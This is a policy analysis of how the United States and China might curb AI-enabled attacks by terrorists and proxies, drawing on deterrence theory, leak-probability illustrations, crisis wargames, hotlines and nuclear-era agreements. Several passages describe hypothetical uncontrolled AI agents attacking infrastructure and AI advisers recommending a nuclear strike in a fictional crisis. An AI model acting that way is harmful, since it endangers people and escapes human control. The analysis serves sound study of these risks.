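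The rest of the argument applies poorly to AI attacks. Governments try hardest to solve the worst attacks, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Lieber and Press found an attribution rate of only 40% for attacks that killed four people or fewer. That figure describes terrorist attacks, not hacking, but the same pattern would be a problem for attributing any AI attack that disrupts hospitals without an obvious death toll. There would also be more suspects than for a nuclear bomb. If the attackers used an open-weight model, anyone could have downloaded it without a government's help.

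A government may also lose control of a dangerous model unintentionally. In *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, Levi considers both authorised transfers and security breaches. A threat of retaliation can stop a leader from ordering a transfer and push him to spend more on security, but it cannot make a weak agency competent. Nor can a threat make a government end a gang's safe haven if that government is unable to arrest the gang.

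The other half of the distinction, that threats restrain states, is also open to doubt. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument about sabotage into three steps: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds artificial superintelligence (ASI), China sabotages American projects in response, and Washington backs down rather than risk a world war. He gives these steps probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming that the previous ones hold, or about 25% for all three. His estimate concerns one extreme case, so it tells us little about whether a threat would stop a government from lending a model to a gang.

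Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to earlier critics that this form of deterrence needs neither retaliation nor attribution, because rivals disrupt a dangerous project before it succeeds. But a state that wrecks a rival's data centre limits the rival's capability, whether or not it changes the rival's intent. This is possible because a leading AI project needs many thousands of chips in buildings that satellites can see. A cell that runs a downloaded model on a few rented machines presents no such target. This seems a better basis for distinguishing states from terrorists than the idea that governments are rational and terrorists are not.

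The two aims also conflict. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, observe that mutual sabotage requires security strong enough to keep non-state actors out of the main AI projects but weak enough for rival states to see inside and interfere. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and recommend defences that would stop a well-resourced terrorist organisation but not the most capable states, since stronger defences could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. This leaves open what happens after a state steals a model. The model's security then depends on how well that state protects its own computers, which terrorists can attack instead.

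### Ten holders and one leak

As an illustration rather than an estimate of real risk, suppose that ten governments or companies hold a dangerous AI capability and that each has a 5% chance every year of leaking it to a terrorist group. Suppose too that a leak by one does not change the chance of a leak by another. The chance that none of them leaks it in a given year is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one leak.

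| Number of holders | Who cuts the risk from 5% to 1% | Yearly chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | Nobody | 40% |
| Ten | The two great powers | 35% |
| Ten | All ten | 9.6% |
| Two | Nobody | 9.8% |
| Two | Both | 2.0% |

When ten parties have the capability, an agreement between the two great powers reduces the danger by about an eighth. Even if those two had perfect security, there would still be a 34% chance of a leak from the other eight. When the two great powers are the only holders, the same agreement removes about four-fifths of the danger. The agreement's value therefore depends heavily on how many others have the capability, and so on how early the two powers act.

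The calculation assumes that leaks are independent, which is almost certainly wrong. If one flaw in widely used software could expose all ten holders, the total risk would be below 40%, because leaks would tend to happen in the same year. But the agreement between the two powers would achieve even less, because the other eight holders' software would still have the flaw.

Thieves may also respond to better security by switching targets. If the two great powers cut their risk of theft to 1% and this pushed the risk at each of the others from 5% to 6%, the total risk would be back at 40%. The two powers would have protected their own models without making anyone safer from an attack.

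Nobody can recall a leaked model, so the risk also grows over the years. At 9.6% a year, the chance of at least one leak within ten years is about 63%. In the best case, with only two careful holders, it is still about 18%. Denial can give hospitals and other likely victims a good deal of time to prepare, but it may well fail within a decade.

### What two powers can do about the others

The strongest case for great-power action is that governments that control the chip makers could restrict what everyone else can build. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that only a handful of companies can make the chips that run the most capable models, and that most of these chips are in large data centres. Chips, unlike ideas, are physical objects that inspectors can count, and controls on them could start without worldwide agreement.

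Both powers are also exposed to the same attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and with China on nuclear, chemical and biological arms out of self-preservation. The United States wants Russia to keep track of its fissile material because a terrorist could use it against an American city. China has the same interest in how well American companies guard their AI models.

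Finally, the two powers have leverage over other countries. They can make access to chips, markets or aid depend on good security, and they can press the governments they protect. In Stedman's cases, a spoiler's patrons were often best placed to influence it. If the two powers used an agreement to bring in the other eight holders, they would move from the second row of the table to the third, which would help far more than anything they can do with their own models.

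However, the others may prefer to free-ride, enjoying the protection while someone else pays for it. Suppose, again for illustration, that any year with a leak brings an attack costing 100 billion dollars, that it strikes one of the ten holders' countries at random, and that cutting a holder's risk to 1% costs a billion dollars a year. One country acting alone lowers the chance of a leak by 2.5 percentage points. That saves the world 2.5 billion dollars a year on average, but it saves the country that paid only a quarter of a billion, so that country would be better off doing nothing. If all ten acted, each would save about 3 billion dollars for the one billion it spends, yet any one of them would still save money by not acting while the other nine did.

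If attackers always struck the United States or China, with equal odds, each of those two would save about 1.3 billion dollars by improving its own security, and would have reason to do so without any agreement. The other eight holders would have no reason to improve theirs. The two powers could pay the eight holders' full cost of 8 billion dollars and still be much better off, because the chance of a leak would fall from 35% to 9.6%. The United States did something similar after the Soviet collapse, when it helped to secure Russia's loose nuclear and chemical material. But each power would like the other to pay, and neither would be keen to press its own friends to improve their security if the other did not do the same. An agreement could help most here, by settling who pays and who persuades whom.

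Free-riding countries leave the work to others, but a great power that uses proxies actively harms the bargain while appearing to keep it. Stedman uses the term "inside spoiler" for a party that signs an agreement and then fails to carry out its main obligations. Such a party tends to work by stealth, complying enough to convince the others of its goodwill while preserving its ability to attack. Proxies suit this strategy well. Delaney's list of ways China might slow American AI includes covertly hiring criminals inside the United States to cut fibre-optic cables or damage the power connections of data centres.

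In the first table's terms, a state with a good proxy can score 4 while the other side believes that both are scoring 3. Reciprocity works against this only if the victim can show who gave the orders. The patron's leverage over the group then helps little, because the patron does not want to use it. Even a patron that sincerely wants peace may be slow to act. Stedman found that patrons often had personal networks and domestic groups that sympathised with the spoiler, and that pressure from them kept support flowing despite the spoiler's outrageous behaviour.

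A promise not to sponsor attacks does little about this, because the victim has to prove sponsorship before it can complain. The September texts do not require a government to investigate any attack from its own territory. That duty would be harder to evade, since a government would break it by doing nothing. Proxies could still avoid it by working from a third country that had not accepted the duty.

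## Theory and exercises: when a third party provokes a crisis

A proxy that works from a third country mainly wants to avoid blame, but a bolder attacker tries to pin the blame on somebody else with a false-flag attack, for example by routing it through another country's servers or copying that country's hacking tools. If one great power then believes that another has attacked it, the attacker may set off a conflict that it could never have started with its own forces.

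### The Cold War idea and its revival

Catalytic escalation began as a Cold War fear that a small or newly nuclear state would deliberately set off a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union and, like a catalyst in a chemical reaction, come out of it unchanged. James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, recounts this history in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The plot was difficult because the plotter needed a nuclear weapon and the victim had to misjudge whose it was. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, acknowledges that many people considered the idea unworkable.

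Johnson thinks AI makes it more plausible that a third party could provoke a crisis between two governments, because the third party no longer needs a bomb. It can interfere with what the two governments see, most ambitiously by breaking into the satellites and radars that warn of incoming missiles. Johnson accepts that this is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, but he expects AI to make it easier. Sulmeyer (2026) supports this expectation in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, arguing that a shortage of experts has been the main barrier to cyberattacks having strategic effects, and that AI relieves that shortage.

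A third party can try to provoke a crisis with little effort by publishing a lie. In 2016 a website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that his country was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said that the story was fictitious. A denial without evidence was enough in that case, but the lie had hurt nobody and the two countries were not in a crisis.

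Johnson worries more about lies spread during a crisis, when officials have too much information and too little time. They therefore rely on quick intuition and tend to see what they already expect. They may also trust an AI system's assessment more than they should.

### Where a call could break the chain

In Johnson's main example, a non-state group (A) attacks two nuclear-armed rivals (B and C) and makes each attack look like the other state's work. Johnson calls this a "double-sided catalytic attack". Neither state traces the attacks to A. B concludes that C is about to attack and strikes first. C sees this as unprovoked aggression, and war begins. A call between B and C could have a different effect at each stage.

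1. A breaks into both states' networks. B can tell C that it is under attack and ask whether C has seen the same thing. A is at its most exposed here, because by attacking both sides it has given each of them evidence that could help to clear the other.
2. Each state concludes that the other did it. B can put the accusation to C privately and ask for records before either government has committed itself in public.
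3. B puts its forces on alert. Johnson's example skips this step, but he warns that states in a crisis easily misread an alert as preparation for an attack. B can explain what it is doing, and C can keep its own forces visibly still. Neither has to know anything about A.
4. B decides to strike first. Arguments about server logs will probably come too late, but C might gain a few hours by offering something that B can check at once, such as pulling back particular ships.
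5. C prepares to retaliate. B really has attacked C by now, so exposing A no longer clears anyone. A call can only help to limit the war.

The first call would be the most useful and is probably the hardest to make. B would be telling a rival, in the middle of an emergency, that intruders are inside its networks. If C is the attacker, B has just confirmed that the attack worked. Routine reporting would make the call easier, because a state that always reports certain events reveals less about how worried it is each time it does so. Under the system proposed before the September summit, such reports could include warnings about rogue AI actors anywhere in the world and notices that a state's own autonomous system had done something its rival might mistake for an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. The agreed texts set no such triggers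 for reporting.

How much evidence the accused state can offer in its defence depends on the accusation. In another of Johnson's scenarios, a third party floods social media with fake satellite images of a state's mobile missile launchers on the move, and the rival state strikes first because it can't check them in time. Johnson notes that the accused state might prevent this by reassuring its rival through a back channel. It could show where the launchers are, although a state that hides its launchers to protect them would be reluctant to do so. In a further scenario, a state hires hackers to fabricate a video of a rival's commanders plotting a strike. The rival would find it much harder to prove that the meeting never took place, and a state accused of a cyberattack usually has the same difficulty proving that it did nothing.

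A crisis channel also has to work quickly. *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2022) describes a fictional war over Taiwan in which an AI system recommends a nuclear strike 85 minutes after a collision at sea. Deepfakes and false-flag operations inflame the crisis within the first 20 minutes. The AI systems advising each side then classify the other's moves as threats, and nobody telephones the other capital. Johnson invented the timetable, so it is not evidence of how fast a real crisis would move. It still sets a demanding standard for a channel, given that the New Mexico hospitals took nearly half of 85 minutes to start unplugging their computers.

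Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University and Melanie Sisson of Brookings have proposed ways to handle such emergencies. An AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* reports that officials could use it to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. In the first hour, officials may only be able to say truthfully that they are still investigating, which is unlikely to reassure a government under attack.

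### What a denial is worth

American and Chinese experts role-played a crisis during unofficial talks, known as a Track 2 dialogue, which a former senior US official described in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). In the scenario, one fictional country's weapon hits a plane and kills another country's pilot, and the first country has to show that an algorithm was at fault. The participants quickly recognised that nobody would believe such a claim between the United States and China. A country could prove an accident only if it had already done a lot of work on safety standards and on making its systems transparent. The official thought this was an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss principles.

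This is one anonymous American's recollection, and he did not say how many people played. But Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese institute, expressed a similar fear in June 2026. It warned that governments may increasingly see system failures as hostile intent, and that this ambiguity could itself destabilise a crisis.

Some invented figures show why a denial should change B's estimate so little. Suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that C attacked it. An innocent C would always deny the attack, and a guilty C would deny it 90% of the time. In 100 such crises, C would be guilty in 60 and deny it in 54 of those. It would be innocent in the other 40 and deny it every time. B would therefore hear 94 denials, 54 of them false, so after hearing a denial it should still think there is a 57% chance that C is guilty.

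Now suppose the channel can also carry evidence that B can check. An innocent C supplies it 70% of the time, and a guilty C successfully fakes it 10% of the time. In the same 100 crises, B receives evidence from an innocent C in 28 and from a guilty C in 6. When B receives evidence, the chance that C is guilty is 6 in 34, or 18%.

| What B receives from C | How often a guilty C sends this | How often an innocent C sends this | Chance that C is guilty |
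|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 60% |
| A denial | 90% | 100% | 57% |
| Checkable evidence | 10% | 70% | 18% |
| No evidence, although B asked for it | 90% | 30% | 82% |

The last row shows a hazard for any channel that promises evidence. In 12 of the 100 crises, C is innocent but fails to supply evidence, and B ends up more suspicious than before it asked. C may have been slow, its officials might not have found the right company, or the company might not have kept its records.

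The result also depends on how suspicious B was at the start. If Johnson is right that leaders in a crisis assume the worst, B might start out 90% sure that C was guilty, instead of 60%. The same evidence would then leave B 56% sure. Better forgery would also leave B suspicious. If a guilty C could fake the evidence half the time, receiving it would lower B's suspicion only from 60% to 52%, barely better than a denial.

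### The evidence a channel has to carry

The most useful evidence is something an innocent government can supply quickly and a guilty one can't easily fake. Server records are promising because they can be checked against the victim's. If hackers used a machine in China to enter a hospital in New Mexico, the hospital's logs would contain the times of the connections, and genuine Chinese records should match them. American officials could withhold some of those times and see whether the Chinese records included them. But a match would show only that the attack came through that machine. To find out who rented it, investigators would need payment records or a suspect to question.

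If a state's own AI system caused the damage, much of the evidence has to exist before the accident, because the rival needs to know what the system was supposed to do and how the state tested it. The Track 2 group was working on shared standards for this evidence and for investigating accidents, so that each country could trust the other to keep the weapon out of service until it had found and fixed the fault.

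The group chose shared standards partly because neither government would let the other run the investigation. The former official told DefenseScoop that China would probably not let American investigators examine a Chinese military accident, and he expected the same reluctance from the United States. An investigator would learn how the weapon works. Even a request for help can give away information, because a rival can learn from the victim's questions which intrusions the victim detected and which it missed.

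An innocent state may have something else to hide. If its own spies are inside the rival's networks, complete records could expose them even though the spies had nothing to do with the attack. Or the records might clear the government but incriminate a gang that it tolerates. The state would then have to choose between remaining a suspect and admitting that it runs a safe haven.

Another obstacle is who sets the rules. One Chinese expert, whose views aisafetychina summarises, wants China and the United States to exchange incident reports and methods of testing models, but says that China would not accept risk-assessment frameworks that the United States alone defined. This matters because evidence is only convincing if both sides have agreed beforehand what counts as evidence. The Track 2 group found that it had to define even basic terms. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took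 part, recalled that the two sides misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until both wrote down their definitions.

### What players do in a crisis

Crisis exercises put people in the place of decision-makers and give them an invented emergency. They are good at showing which options players choose and what information players lack. They can't measure the probability of a war, because the designers choose the emergency and the players don't face the real consequences of their decisions.

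The exercise closest to the hospital case came from RAND, an American research organisation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs, starting in spring 2025. In total, 50 players acted as the US president's senior national security advisers; 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the scenario, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were reported worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. After the players had discussed what to do, the organisers moved the story on by a week and revealed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack.

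The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to quickly forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The players saw that they could not do all of this. If the American government had mobilised against China on the first day, it would have lost the Chinese cooperation it needed on the seventh.

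Players in all four runs said it would help to set up a back channel with China on rogue AI before a crisis. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening critical infrastructure defences and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But they leaned towards more aggressive responses because they were unsure whether more attacks were coming.

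Smith and colleagues do not count how many players favoured each course of action, and the organisers changed the scenario slightly between runs. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise can't show whether Chinese officials would have answered a call or been believed. The finding that attribution determines the response is still fairly strong, because it came up in every run with quite different groups of players.

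Other exercises point to problems within governments that arise before they contact one another. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, players who had no agreed thresholds spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Governments that relied on a developer's own account of its model also could not judge the risk with confidence. A government in that position would struggle to confirm that it was not responsible for a crisis, let alone reassure a rival.

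It is difficult to measure how doubt about an attacker's identity affects a decision. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes mock cabinet meetings in which American experts responded to massive cyberattacks by Russia, China or Iran, with varying certainty about who was responsible. The scenarios also differed in destructiveness and international setting, so those factors might explain any difference in the experts' responses.

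*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a larger game that allows a more controlled comparison. The International Crisis Wargame had 580 players in 115 teams, with sessions at American military colleges, at universities, and in Norway and Thailand, among other places. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. Some teams, chosen at random, had a cyber weapon that would probably disable the neighbour's nuclear command system. Some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. Other teams faced both conditions or neither.

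In the milder of two scenarios, no team launched a nuclear attack. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first, and 9% of teams used theirs. All of those teams had been given the cyber weapon. Among teams with the cyber weapon and no weakness of their own, 21% used nuclear weapons, compared with 11% of teams with both. No team with only the weakness used them, and many players on those teams said the weakness made them more cautious.

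Schneider and colleagues conclude that misplaced confidence was more dangerous than fear. That is partly reassuring about false flags, because confusion alone did not make players turn to nuclear weapons. It also suggests that a false flag does most harm when it removes doubt, as in Johnson's example, where B is convinced of C's guilt. A call that only made B less sure might therefore help a good deal. But this inference goes beyond what the game tested. The players always knew who their adversary was, and their uncertainty was about their own command system. They also faced no live opponent, so they never had to decide whether to believe a message.

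More worryingly, several teams tried to protect themselves against the weakness by giving lower commanders or automated systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if anyone successfully attacked the command system. Under that order, Party A could cause a nuclear launch by hacking alone, and C's call would reach a leader who no longer controlled the decision.

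The game also suggests why states might be reluctant to open their records. In the second scenario, more than four-fifths of the teams that had the cyber weapon used it. If real governments value such weapons as highly as those teams did, they will want to keep their access to a rival's networks secret even when they did not carry out the attack.

In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran crisis games as a randomised trial, with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that varying how far a rival had adopted AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. This gives some reason to doubt that AI must make every crisis more dangerous, though the games were not about third-party attacks.

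On 21 July 2026 the same institute ran an exercise for members of two committees of the House of Representatives. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a Taiwan crisis set in summer 2027, in which a bipartisan group played Washington and a custom AI agent, trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played Beijing. The simulated attacks threatened the transport and logistics networks that American forces would need, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). Lawmakers may learn a lot about Chinese attacks from this exercise, but they can learn much less about false flags, because the scenario cast China as the adversary from the start. An agent trained on China's past attacks is also not a good stand-in for a Chinese official who calls to deny responsibility.

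### How a channel could fail

One objection is that no catalytic nuclear war has ever occurred, as Johnson acknowledges. That record is reassuring about the old form of the danger, in which a plotter needed a bomb, but less so about the new form, in which a plotter needs only a convincing intrusion or forgery. Even in the new form, two governments would have to be wrong at the same time and act before either found out. Most teams in the war game also showed restraint, which suggests that a nuclear outcome would be rare. Non-nuclear outcomes are more likely and could still cause great harm. For example, Washington could retaliate against Chinese power stations for an attack that a gang had carried out.

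A channel might also fail when the two governments need it. BOL News reports that experts doubt how well the existing US–China military channel works in fast-moving crises, and the record of nuclear hotlines is mixed. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) recommends regular, narrowly scoped meetings modelled on the two countries' existing maritime consultations. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise calls for Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking. Officials who talk every few months are more likely to know whom to call and to notice when an answer is out of character, but this can't help much if a leader has ordered them not to answer.

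Attackers might target the hotline itself. Cimbala (2018), in *Nuclear Crisis Management and Deterrence*, warns that cyberwar can disrupt communications between governments during a crisis or confuse their assessments of events. Players in one of RAND's runs thought that a rogue AI agent would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications and that the government would need a separate, trusted system. A forged message could be worse than losing the hotline. If Party A can fake an official's voice, it can send B a confession or a threat in C's name, and B may believe it because it came through the hotline. B and C would need a way to authenticate each message without relying on recognising a voice or a face.

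The hardest problem is a caller who does speak for the other government but is lying. A state that has attacked through a proxy can use the channel to blame a third party, or to ask for time to investigate while it prepares the next attack. Each successful use of the channel makes this more tempting, because a government that has told the truth in ten small incidents will find it easier to deceive its rival in a large one. The government receiving the call can partly protect itself by taking the steps that RAND's players wanted regardless of who was to blame. If the hospitals can keep working and the damaged networks are isolated, Washington can wait for the server records instead of deciding that night whether Beijing is telling the truth.

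## What past agreements did about nuclear terrorism and cybercrime

The United States has at least twice had to reassure Moscow about American military activity soon after an attack by a third party. In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship in the eastern Mediterranean. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain that American carrier aircraft were heading for the ship to investigate. On 11 September 2001 the State Department told Russia that a heightened American military alert was not directed at it. Neither message did anything about the attackers. Past agreements have been fairly good at this kind of reassurance. They have kept weapons from third parties mainly where governments could lock up or destroy something physical, and they have achieved much less against hackers.

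### Calls and notifications

The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The United States proposed it that December, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and a teletype link opened on 30 August, according to a history by the Stanley Center (2020), an American policy organisation. The proposal did not list the events that would justify a message, but generally reserved the link for military crises that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*. That was as vague as the AI texts of September 2026. But the 1963 memorandum made each government responsible for keeping its end working at all times and for getting messages promptly to its leader. An annex settled the equipment and the costs.

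The hotline was meant to stop the two governments misreading each other. The White House's presidential directive *Installation and Operation of the Direct Communications Link* (1985) describes that purpose without mentioning any third party.

The 1971 *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (text from the U.S. Department of State) requires each party to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. The party whose weapon is involved must try to make it safe. Each must also report signs that someone is interfering with its missile warning systems, if the interference could start a war. This last duty would cover the most ambitious intruders in James Johnson's scenarios.

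These rules would have fully covered a stolen Soviet warhead. If terrorists had built a bomb themselves, the duty to notify would still have applied, but neither government would have had to disarm the bomb, because neither would have owned it.

In June 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a common understanding about their 1971 agreement. The understanding dealt with nuclear incidents involving unauthorised or unknown users, including terrorists. An American official said that this and a second understanding signed with it "break no new ground", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*. The 1971 text did already cover unauthorised incidents, but the new understanding established in advance that the two governments would discuss a terrorist's bomb. The United States and China have not yet agreed that they would discuss a terrorist's AI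 model.

Some Americans wanted much more. In 1983 a working group led by two senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, proposed two nuclear risk reduction centres that would stay in close contact during an incident of nuclear terrorism. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Blechman and Krepon (1986) suggested that the centres' staffs could eventually plan together for nuclear threats from terrorist groups. Blechman and Krepon accepted that Moscow might use the centres to spread disinformation or collect intelligence, but thought that professional staff could manage these risks.

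The 1987 agreement created the centres but left out the joint planning. Gottemoeller and Zhukov explain in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023) that Americans worried about third parties, while Soviet leaders were preoccupied with a direct conflict with the United States. Some American commentators also suspected the Reagan administration of shrinking the proposal to keep Congress out of the negotiations. The centres came to handle notices that other treaties required, such as warnings of missile launches. The AI talks of 2026 similarly went from a proposal about non-state actors in May to a text that omitted them in September.

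The narrow version has lasted well. On 11 September 2001 the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, sent his message through the centre. Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush that day, and offered help. This was an easy test, because relations were good and anyone could see on television who was under attack.

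In 1995, Norwegian scientists told Russia's foreign ministry that they were about to launch a weather research rocket, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. Russian radar operators saw an unexplained missile, and President Boris Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that Russia's Nuclear Risk Reduction Centre, which is part of the defence ministry, would have delivered the warning. That seems likely, though nobody can test it. A warning about AI would often start in a company, so it would have to pass through more organisations.

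The centres also kept working after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2022 the American centre sent 1,182 notices under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and received 891. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, but technicians went on testing the line every two hours. Staff don't need a minister's permission to send a routine notice, which helps to explain why the traffic continued after most other contacts stopped. Gottemoeller and Zhukov expect China to find this difficult, because its government is not used to communicating routinely without constant supervision.

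They also concede that the centres did nothing about Russia's nuclear threats. The centres were built to deal with misunderstandings, and Russia made those threats deliberately.

### Securing and removing the material

As the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were about to inherit nuclear weapons, and Russia's own stores were poorly protected. A hotline could not reduce these dangers. In 1991 Congress passed an amendment by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to pay for securing and dismantling the Soviet arsenal.

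By May 2013 the Nunn–Lugar programme had deactivated 7,616 of about 13,300 warheads and destroyed 926 intercontinental missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency ran the programme, and its *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) also lists more than 4,100 tonnes of chemical agent destroyed, security upgrades at 24 weapons storage sites and 616 train shipments of nuclear weapons.

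Much of this work had little to do with terrorists, who could not have used a missile silo or a strategic bomber. The locks, guards and trains mattered more, because they protected weapons that a thief might have stolen. Even a deactivated warhead needs guarding, because it contains fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible. The US Department of Energy improved security at Russian nuclear sites and helped Russia shut down the reactors that made its plutonium.

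The surest protection was to take the material away. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a factory in Kazakhstan to Tennessee. After that, keeping it from thieves no longer depended on the factory's guards or on good relations between the two governments.

Cooperation was possible because the owners wanted help and the United States paid for it. In its 2013 budget, the Obama administration requested around $880 million for all its threat reduction work in the former Soviet states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. That is small compared with defence spending, though large for aid. It fits the earlier calculation about leaks, in which two exposed powers were better off even after paying for everyone else's security.

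The joint security work depended on tolerable relations as well as money. Russia ended most of it at the end of 2014, after it had annexed Crimea and the United States had imposed sanctions. A 2017 opinion piece published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained that nearly all cooperation against nuclear terrorism had ceased. The earlier elimination of missiles and removal of uranium from Kazakhstan were not undone, but fences and alarms need upkeep, and American inspectors could no longer check that it was being done. *Reimagining Risk Reduction* (2025), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, makes the broader criticism that much of the progress after the Cold War came from the inertia of earlier decades and did not mark the start of a safer world.

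### The Khan network and the rules for everyone else

While Americans were helping Russia guard its nuclear material, the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan was selling the technology to make more. Khan had learned about uranium centrifuges while working for a Dutch company in the 1970s. He took the designs home and ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb. From the late 1980s, he and a network of suppliers sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and they also gave Libya a bomb design. A factory in Malaysia made parts, and middlemen in Dubai arranged shipments. The network collapsed after October 2003, when Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

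US–Russian arrangements could do little to stop Khan's nuclear trade. Khan did not need Russian uranium, his customers were governments, and his suppliers were private firms and middlemen in other countries. Most of those countries belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as the United States and Russia did, but their export controls did not stop the trade. The United States also had reasons to avoid pressing Pakistan, whose help it needed against Soviet forces in Afghanistan in the 1980s and against al-Qaida after 2001. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan did not let foreign investigators question him directly.

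*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, which the Council adopted in April 2004, requires all states to refrain from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also adopt and enforce laws against such activity, according to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The Council could impose these rules on countries that had never agreed to them because it acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It first declared the spread of such weapons a threat to international peace, according to a briefing by Chatham House, a London research institute.

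According to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*, the United States circulated a draft of the resolution among the Council's five permanent members for months before the ten elected members or the public could debate it. Other countries had some reason to resent this, but it shows one way a few powers can turn an understanding among themselves into a duty for every country.

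Enforcement is weak. The resolution calls for "appropriate" laws but leaves each government to decide what is appropriate, and the committee that receives the reports cannot inspect a factory or punish a country that does little. Passing a law also does not give a government the ability to police its own workshops. Pakistan did adopt a stricter export law in September 2004. Either the resolution or the embarrassment over Khan may have prompted it, and the two came too close together to separate their effects.

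In 2006 Bush and Putin launched the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a voluntary partnership whose members promised to secure nuclear material, detect smuggling and deny terrorists a safe haven. China was one of the 13 countries that adopted these principles at the first meeting, according to NTI's *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)*, and membership later grew to about ninety. The members mostly trained together. In 2008, for instance, Kazakhstan and eight other states practised responding to terrorists seizing a nuclear facility near Almaty.

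A country could apply by writing a letter endorsing the Initiative's principles. This made it easy for the Initiative to grow but gave it little power over its members. Conrad Olson, then a research assistant at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, noted that it was still an informal grouping when Barack Obama called in 2009 for it to become a lasting institution. At the time, it depended heavily on its two chairmen, the United States and Russia.

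The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism depended on cooperation between the United States and Russia, which proved to be a weakness. *President Putin Affirms Importance of GICNT* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2019) records that Putin was still sending the Initiative encouraging messages in 2019. In 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, the Initiative paused all its official meetings "until further notice". The announcement quoted by NTI gives no reason, but the war is the obvious explanation. Almost ninety other countries, few of which had any part in the dispute, lost a forum for countering nuclear terrorism. *Dimming Prospects for U.S.-Russia Nonproliferation Cooperation* (Dalton, Hibbs and colleagues, 2024) found that the two powers' alignment on Iran and North Korea was also unravelling.

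### A cyber line and a promise about theft

In June 2013, Obama and Putin agreed to extend arrangements for reducing nuclear risk to cybersecurity. Technical teams would exchange information about malicious software, and the nuclear risk reduction centres would pass on notices about worrying incidents. A direct voice line would connect a White House cybersecurity official with Russia's Security Council.

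The best-known use of the centres was on 31 October 2016, when the Obama administration sent Russia a warning about interference in the coming presidential election. The administration had publicly accused Russia of directing the hacking of political organisations more than three weeks earlier, so there was no misunderstanding left to clear up. The channel also gave the United States no new way to make Russia stop.

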